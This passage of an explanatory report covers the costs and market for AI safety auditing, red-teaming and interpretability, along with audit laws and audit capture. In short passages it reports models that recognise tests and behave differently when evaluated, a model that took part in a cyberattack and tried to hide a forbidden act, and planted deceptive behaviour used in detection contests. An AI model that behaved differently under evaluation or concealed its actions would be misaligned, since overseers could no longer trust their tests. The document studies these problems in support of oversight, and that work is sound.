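Late in 2026, several researchers argued that dictionaries may be unnecessary because neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had believed. The idea had already gained some support in January, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do. An explanation of a given behaviour therefore need not involve more neurons than features. Steinhardt, who compared AI evaluation to solar power, is one of the paper's four authors.

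Cammarata makes the boldest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

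Cammarata thinks researchers had misread the early evidence about confusing neurons. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated functions of a neuron are extensions of one original function. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated.

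*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested the idea more formally on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

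Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a related conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron may still serve different purposes at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

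If these findings hold, nobody would need to train a dictionary for each new model. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 920,000 poles at two per neuron. At 60 cents each, an agent could describe them for about $550,000, compared with about $1.3 million for training the dictionaries and labelling their features in the earlier example. Most of that saving comes from having fewer things to label, so a smaller dictionary would narrow the gap. The larger benefit may be that researchers could start on a new model immediately.

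The saving would come from a discovery about how networks work, better tools, and AI agents cheap enough to examine neurons in bulk. The number of models already audited would matter little. The cost would drop once instead of falling steadily with each doubling of output. Demand may still have helped, since Goodfire presumably expects customers for better methods. But that would be induced innovation rather than learning-by-doing, and a research grant might have had the same effect.

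In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. A developer might therefore use neurons for a quick first look and pay for a trained classifier where missing something would be dangerous.

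Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the number of neurons to examine grew more slowly than the model did. Even so, 286,000 is far too many for a person to read. An auditor would need software to pick out the few that matter for a particular question, and would have to trust its selection.

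The tests so far have also been on open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer. The behaviours that matter most for safety may also be rare. A change that raises average error by 2.9% could remove a behaviour that occurs only once in a million conversations, and a description that fits a neuron's usual activity might not mention it.

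### Which parts could have a learning curve

Automated red-teaming and the labelling of neurons or features are the parts of safety work that most resemble factory production, and they have several of the traits that helped costs fall in other industries. One Petri run produces hundreds of conversations, so a developer can see the effect of a change within hours. The developer can also replace the judge model without replacing the auditor model. Labelling repeats a small task millions of times, and each label can be tested in much the same way.

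Interpretability investigations are more like insulating old buildings, because each one must be customised. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work at Anthropic that includes finding out why a model took part in a cyberattack or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do. Each incident raises different questions about what the model was thinking and what influenced its decision. Investigators probably improve with practice and can reuse their tools, as California's solar installers did, but they are unlikely to handle enough serious incidents for costs to fall far.

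The requirements of both red-teaming and interpretability keep changing. Solar manufacturers learned to make a product that stayed much the same, but when a red team finds flaws, developers fix them, which makes some of the team's experience obsolete. In interpretability, researchers keep changing the method. If auditors switched to studying neurons, someone who had spent two years learning to train dictionaries could no longer use part of that experience.

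Red-teaming and interpretability also depend on different scarce resources. Red teams need experts who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. Interpretability needs people who understand the methods and, for outside auditors, access to a model's internals. Funders can pay to train more people, but they can't get auditors access if the developer refuses to provide it.

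### Writing a rule for interpretability

Some proposals would create demand for interpretability although it is still immature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the American government fund research through grants, prizes and purchase commitments, and favour more interpretable systems when it buys AI. An agency could treat a poor understanding of a system as an extra cost when comparing bids. But it would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult. The memo also says standard metrics may be premature.

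A rule that named a method would soon be out of date. If a regulator had required feature dictionaries at the start of 2025, developers might now be paying to train them while researchers debated whether they were necessary. The field's aims have changed too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving particular safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. A mandate for a complete explanation of a model's workings would have required something that two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

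A rule could instead specify a problem and leave the method open. Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. A regulator could require any developer that reports a very low rate to show that the model had not just noticed the test. Developers could use interpretability or another method, and a cheaper one would be welcome if it detected the problem equally well.

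Competitions could show which methods are good enough to rely on. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, a research funding programme, plans a contest in which red teams prepare deceptive behaviour and blue teams try to detect it without knowing what to look for. A tool that works only when its makers already know the answer would fail. A government could run a similar contest before requiring a method, and repeat it as models change.

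Timing is another obstacle. Anthropic uses interpretability in all its recent published safety assessments, but warned in 2026 that applying these techniques to new frontier models could take longer than the time available before release. Under a strict deadline, developers would have to either delay a release or do shallower work. A regulator could require quick, established checks before release and allow longer investigations afterwards, but people would then be exposed to any problem that only the longer investigations could find.

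Access may be easier to specify than results. Outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals whether they use dictionaries, neurons or a method not yet invented. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) promises a policy proposal by 15 December on what access they need, who should fund them and how to protect their independence. A rule guaranteeing secure access would not ensure competent work, but it would let outside firms compete to provide it and try better methods without waiting for a developer's permission.

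## How much demand current rules create

Few current rules require AI developers to pay outsiders to examine their models. Most require developers to assess risks and publish documents, which their own staff can do. In-house testing also builds experience, but it stays inside one company, and independent testing firms get no sales from it.

### Testing, publishing and hiring an outsider

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate and red-team their most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified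 evaluator and can't find one. The code therefore requires less outside testing when evaluators are scarce, which is when more demand might attract people into the field.

US states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The first draft of the RAISE Act did, but the clause was removed before the governor signed it, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

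In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has followed its own framework and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. How much outside testing, such as red-teaming, a developer must buy therefore depends on how much its framework promises.

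The fine for skipping the Illinois audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that cared only about money would not pay much more than that for an audit, though most would also worry about their reputation.

Federal agencies could create demand through their contracts, but so far they mainly ask for paperwork. Under a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, agencies that buy language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and must obtain documents such as a summary of the model's training and known limits. An April 2025 memo requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that influence who gets benefits, before using them. Neither memo requires the seller to hire an outside safety auditor.

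The largest immediate source of audits is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

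The accord had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

| Instrument | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Duty to hire an outsider |
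|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Sometimes, in summary | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Developer sets its own method | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Developer sets its own method | Yes | No |
| Illinois (2027, audits from 2028) | Developer sets its own method | Yes | Yearly compliance audit |
| Federal procurement | Agencies test some systems | Documents for the buyer | No |
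| White House accord | Companies monitor their own models | Roadmap for controls | Yes, but voluntary |

None of these instruments requires a developer to buy interpretability work. The accord is also not mandated demand in the strict sense, because it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they revealed.

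Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a loophole in the accord and asks in a Fortune article who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work. But the question is fair, because a company that may choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

### How many audits that makes

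Suppose the six companies that signed the accord and two others count as large frontier developers. If each hires an auditor once a year, Illinois's rules will create demand for eight audits a year.

Some proposals would create more demand. A Massachusetts bill, which the state's two legislative chambers are still negotiating, would require a yearly compliance audit and an outside evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Eight developers would together need about 24 risk evaluations a year. In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require licensed auditors to examine each developer twice a year, according to *The Auditor* (thesythesis.ai).

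If auditors have already done 100 comparable audits, another 24 a year would bring the total to 200 in a little over four years. At solar's learning rate of 20%, an audit would then cost 20% less. A second doubling, to 400, would take another eight years and bring the total saving to 36%. The table applies the same assumptions to the other rules.

| Source of demand | Audits a year | Years to the first doubling | Saving after ten years |
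|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, if the companies repeat the audit yearly | 6 | 16.7 | 14% |
| Illinois | 8 | 12.5 | 17% |
| Draft Great American AI Act | 16 | 6.3 | 26% |
| Massachusetts risk evaluations | 24 | 4.2 | 33% |

The rows can't be added, because one audit may satisfy several rules. A version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, provided that standard also requires independent audits. That would spare developers a duplicate audit, but it would also slow learning.

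The starting figure of 100 matters as much as the yearly number. If auditors have done only ten comparable audits, 24 a year will bring the total to 250 after ten years. That is 4.6 doublings, for a saving of about 65%. A young industry gets through its first few doublings quickly. But this assumes that the audits are comparable, and checking whether a company followed its own framework has little in common with searching a model for dangerous abilities.

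Common standards would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes sorting audits by the level of assurance they give, from limited to very high, with auditors getting more access at each level. The proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs audit standards but does no audits itself, with contributions from researchers at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If a law specified one of these levels, auditors would at least be repeating roughly the same job.

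Even the busiest of these markets would be small in dollar terms. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. If an audit takes six specialists three months, it would cost about $700,000 at that rate. Twenty-four audits a year would cost about $17 million and occupy 36 people full time. A saving of 33% after ten years would be worth about $5.5 million a year to the whole industry. The Great American AI Act would spend $100 million a year on its auditing programme, far more than the learning curve would save, so the case for a mandate of this size would have to rest on what the audits found.

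### Tests of ordinary business software

The market for checking everyday uses of AI is much larger. In November 2024 the British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* counted 524 firms in the United Kingdom that supplied AI assurance (testing, auditing and certification), of which only 84 specialised in it. Together the 524 firms employed 12,572 people and contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). The government thought this contribution could grow to more than £6.53 billion by 2035 if it removed certain barriers.

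That workforce is about 350 times the 36 specialists who would do the frontier audits. But having many buyers doesn't guarantee a learning curve, because they need different tests. A hospital needs to know whether a system leaves drugs out of its summaries of patients' notes. A bank might want to test a loan model for discrimination, and a shop might want to check whether its chatbot invents discounts. If firms bought 12,000 tests a year, divided equally among 600 kinds, there would be 20 of each kind, fewer than the 24 frontier evaluations.

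The software for running tests and reporting the results is common to all 600 kinds, so it could improve with all 12,000 jobs. But a tester would still have to find out what could go wrong in each new business.

EU rules add less to this demand than they might appear to. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to show that they meet its standards, but providers can assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into line with the rules and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. That verification budget would pay for standard checklists and software, but not for a week of a skilled red team's time.

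Demand from ordinary businesses could still help frontier testing by keeping testing firms solvent between large contracts and giving junior staff experience. But staff won't learn much from this work about biological weapons or about models that recognise when they are being tested, so a government that wanted cheaper frontier audits could not rely on the size of the general assurance market.

### Regulators that compete for customers

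A different kind of mandate would reward testers for finding better methods. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and let private companies work out how to achieve them. The scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate at which AI agents leak personal data.
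2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods meet the target.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator writes the detailed rules for its clients, tests their systems and enforces the rules.
5. The government checks the regulators' results and takes away the licence of any that fall short.

A regulator that invents a cheaper test can cut its fees and win customers, so the scheme should induce innovation as well as practice. It also leaves the choice of method open, as the American sulphur permits did.

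Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would fix the required outcome and supervise regulators closely enough to enforce it, so they could compete only on the cost and convenience of reaching it. This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can count leaks of personal data fairly soon after they happen, but disasters are too rare for this approach. If the target were one disaster per 1,000 model-years and companies had 24 frontier models in use, the first disaster would take about 42 years on average if regulators met the target. Even if the true rate under every regulator were ten times the target, about four years would pass on average before anyone had direct evidence of it. In the meantime, the government would have to judge regulators by their tests, which is the problem the scheme was supposed to avoid.

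There may also be too few customers for real competition. Four regulators sharing eight developers would have two clients each, and a regulator that offended one of them could lose half its income. Splitting the work would also slow learning if the four kept their methods secret. Each would then have a quarter of the experience of a single firm, or two doublings less, so at a 20% learning rate its costs would be 56% higher than the single firm's. But a single firm would have no rival to make it pass on the savings, and the price of pneumococcal vaccine suggests how much a new competitor can affect prices.

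A government that licensed private regulators would still need its own experts to tell good regulators from bad ones. Those experts would come from the same small group that the private regulators and developers were trying to hire.

American lawmakers have borrowed the licensing but less of the competition over methods. Several recent bills call the auditors "independent verification organizations". The Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee them, and a new Virginia law requires state officials to study whether such a system is feasible. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, while auditors in Illinois only check whether developers followed their own practices. Irwin reports that the FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in this Congress, although both safety advocates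 and AI companies have praised its auditing section.

### Who would keep buying without a law

Demand that depends entirely on a law ends if the law does. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder and OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks private buyers could create some of the demand. Insurers or investors might refuse to deal with unaudited AI companies, Fortune reports. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, insures against failures of AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in better audits.

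In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them might have to produce an audit to get its cover back, which would create demand for audits without new legislation.

An insurer gains from an audit if the audit lowers expected claims by more than its fee. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million and the chance of a full claim is 2% a year. If an audit leads the developer to fix enough faults to halve that chance, the insurer saves an average of $500,000 a year. The insurer could then give the developer a discount of up to that amount for having the audit without losing money.

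Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. If an audit cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, society would gain $50 million a year on average, but an insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million would gain only $25,000. It wouldn't ask for a $700,000 audit. A law requiring developers to carry far more cover would raise the insurer's stake, if any insurer was willing to sell it, but such a law would itself be a mandate.

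Corporate customers are probably the more dependable buyers. Cloud software companies already pay for an outside report on their security controls, known as SOC 2, because customers ask to see one before they sign, though no general law requires it. An AI developer could show the same audit report to thousands of customers, so their demand might support a more expensive audit without creating many more audits. But customers would mostly ask about failures that could hurt their own businesses, so testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would probably still need a mandate.

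Developers already pay for some outside testing for their own reasons. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes an industry whose main customers are the developers it audits. These developers may want better models or good publicity, and they may also hope that voluntary audits will prevent stricter rules. If avoiding stricter rules is their main reason, their demand would shrink once lawmakers lost interest.

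### Fees may rise before they fall

The first effect of a mandate may well be higher prices. A law can be signed much faster than auditors can be trained, and a developer with a deadline for an audit can't wait for prices to fall. In October 2026, the Business Index already reported a "serious pay rise" for people who inspect AI. A 25% rise in the cost of an audit would cancel the entire 20% saving from the first doubling.

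Few people can do the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself. Auditing firms also compete for staff with the companies they audit. According to thesythesis.ai, this makes AI auditing different from financial auditing, because anyone able to check a frontier model either came from a developer or could work at one. Developers can pay more, so a mandate might bid up wages without producing many more auditors.

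The estimate of 36 specialists may also be far too low. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the team that built the system. He says nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. With 20 specialists instead of six, each three-month audit would cost $2.3 million, and 24 audits a year would keep 120 people busy.

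Politics narrows the choice of evaluators further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. If officials ruled those evaluators out, the country would lose some of its most experienced testers just as demand rose.

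Didech, an Illinois legislator, told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the audits required in Illinois. That may be right, since accountants know how to check whether a company followed its written procedures, and the law requires little more. Accountants would be much less useful for the Massachusetts evaluations, which require someone to judge how dangerous a model is. Audits that are easier to staff are therefore likely to reveal less about the model.

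Restricted access raises costs as well. Independent auditors typically get only the access to a model that any customer can buy, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, so they cannot see its internals or its training. The Illinois text entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read everything on its premises and can limit what they copy or write down. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to use its own software or carry tools from one client to the next. Chiodo adds that documents are useless, no matter how many there are, if the auditors can't talk to the staff.

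An auditor's presence can even change the result. Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Auditors working inside a company might therefore have to disguise their tests, which takes time.

Governments can ease the shortage by giving notice. Illinois legislators moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028, which gives firms almost 18 months from the signing of the law to recruit, compared with the three months that the accord's signatories had. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on a federal bill with Don Beyer, told Transformer that the bill would have the government do some of the auditing until enough private auditors were available. That might keep early fees down, provided the government did not hire away the few auditors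 that private firms already had.

### The cost to smaller companies

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it helps large companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Where a rule applies to companies of all sizes, compliance does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $700,000 audit is 7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but 0.14% for one that takes in $500 million.

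The Illinois law avoids most of this problem. Its audit requirement, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, covers only developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short report when they release a model, but they can reuse the document they normally publish. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

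The argument is stronger against rules for ordinary business systems. By the Commission's figures, compliance and verification would add roughly 5% to 9% to the cost of an average high-risk system. A large supplier that sells the same system to a hundred customers can spread most of that cost across them, but a small supplier with one customer can't. Cheaper testing software would help the small supplier most, so a learning curve could reduce the burden that a mandate creates in this case.

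If companies are exempted by revenue, a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it sold anything, and Illinois would not require an audit until its revenue passed the threshold. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that start-up, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied. A government could pay for that first test, much as it might give a small company a tax credit or grant, and charge for full audits only once the company had the income to afford them.

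## When required checks become formalities, and what has prevented it

A developer that has to buy an audit may not want to learn much from it. A clean report satisfies the law, while a report of serious flaws could delay a release, alarm customers and help anyone who later sues. The developer is therefore likely to meet the wording of the rule without providing the protection lawmakers wanted.

### How a certificate gets cheaper

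Nobody has to take a bribe for this to happen. It can come about through ordinary competition:

1. A law requires developers to get a report from an outside auditor, but lets them choose and pay the auditor.
2. Developers favour auditors who charge little, take up little staff time and usually approve.
3. An auditor who reports serious flaws may lose the client, and other developers may hear why.
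4. Regulators and customers can see that an audit took place but not how hard the auditor looked, so a developer that buys a weak check appears as responsible as one that buys a strong check.
5. Thorough auditors lose business until they cut their hours or leave the market.

The price of an audit then falls because auditors examine less. Suppose a typical model has 20 serious flaws, an auditor's time costs $200 an hour, and each hour of searching uncovers 0.4% of the remaining flaws. After h hours, the auditor has found about 20 × (1 − e^(−h/250)) flaws. Suppose also that auditors never get better at the work, but competition leads them to spend 20% fewer hours on each audit every time the cumulative number of audits doubles.

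| Audits to date | Hours per audit | Price | Flaws found | Flaws missed | Cost per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | $100,000 | 17 | 3 | $5,800 |
| 20 | 400 | $80,000 | 16 | 4 | $5,000 |
| 40 | 320 | $64,000 | 14 | 6 | $4,400 |
| 80 | 256 | $51,200 | 13 | 7 | $4,000 |

These prices would imply a learning rate of 20%, the same as for solar panels. The cost per flaw found also falls, because auditors find flaws fastest in the early hours of a search and a shorter audit cuts the later hours. Only the number of missed flaws, which more than doubles, shows that the audits have become worse, and nobody knows that number in a real audit. If auditors had learned to search more efficiently, they would still find 17 flaws after 80 audits, but in 256 hours.

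The American scrubber mandate had a similar weakness, since Popp found that it made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more sulphur.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City created one of the first legal markets for AI audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and race, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws apply.

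For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

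Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff. This may partly explain why 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered all 116 audits they could find and reported in *Auditing the Audits* that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier result than it appears to, because each audit covers many combinations of race and sex. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one. Auditors were therefore disclosing at least some bad numbers. The larger problem was that many of the numbers were of little use for judging how the tools treated applicants.

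In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made a similar worst-case assumption for each group in turn and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

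When an employer has too few records of real applicants, the city allows auditors to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about equal across groups, so an audit that uses them will usually make any tool look fair. Another auditor passed tools even when most applicants' details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

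Employers can also share an audit, because the law lets auditors pool records from several companies that use the same tool. Several reports on software from the vendor HireVue contained identical results. Sharing lowers the cost for everyone, and a shared audit is no less informative if every company uses the tool in the same way. But employers often set their own cut-off scores, and an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Sharing is safer for tests of a frontier model because every customer gets much the same product, although a customer's own instructions and software can still change how the model behaves.

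Pooling different jobs can hide discrimination too. Suppose a tool advances 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for office jobs, but the reverse for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, the pooled rates are both 45% and the ratio is 1. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

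The city's rules give a lenient auditor a lot of discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules mostly let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculation is also simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their auditing company, Eticas.ai, adapted its broader bias test into software that meets the law's specific requirements. They also list problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. Such software probably makes compliance cheaper, but if employers buy only what the law requires, they have no reason to pay for the broader test.

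The city itself did little checking. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the law's first two years, published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

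Enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Better enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but it would not by itself make the audits more informative, because the rules allow many of their defects.

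### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

A required test can be a formality even if the auditor is honest. As Arbel pointed out when discussing tax credits, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer could improve its safety score just by releasing a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway.

Suppose the correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability is 0.9 across many models. General ability would then account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared). Suppose also that each extra point on a test of general ability normally comes with 0.8 points on the safety benchmark. If a new model gains 15 points in ability and 13 in safety, the ability gain alone would predict 12 of those 13 points. Only the remaining point could be evidence of extra safety work, and even that might be chance.

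A benchmark like this still has some use, because users benefit if more capable models make fewer false statements, whatever the reason. But a mandate that rewarded the whole 13-point gain would reward progress that would have happened anyway, and the cost of each point of "safety" would seem to fall as models improved. Before adopting a benchmark, a regulator could compare existing models' scores on it with their general ability, which takes little work when developers have already published both. The regulator could then base the requirement on the part of the gain that general ability does not predict.

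This correction would be wrong for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a model that gives better help with biological weapons is more dangerous even if its general ability fully explains the improvement.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Financial auditors' dependence on their clients has been a problem for much longer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the case of Enron, an American company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

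Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence of the problem than a single scandal, which can't show how common it is. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

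According to the same article, Congress responded to the accounting scandals with a 2002 law that created a body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Illinois AI law and the White House accord likewise leave AI developers to hire their own auditors.

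A few large auditors might protect their reputations better than many small ones, since each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this but think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

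The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed certification and had to renew it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors could charge so little because they often skipped some of the measurements.

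Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the other half for a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees on average, which covered the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
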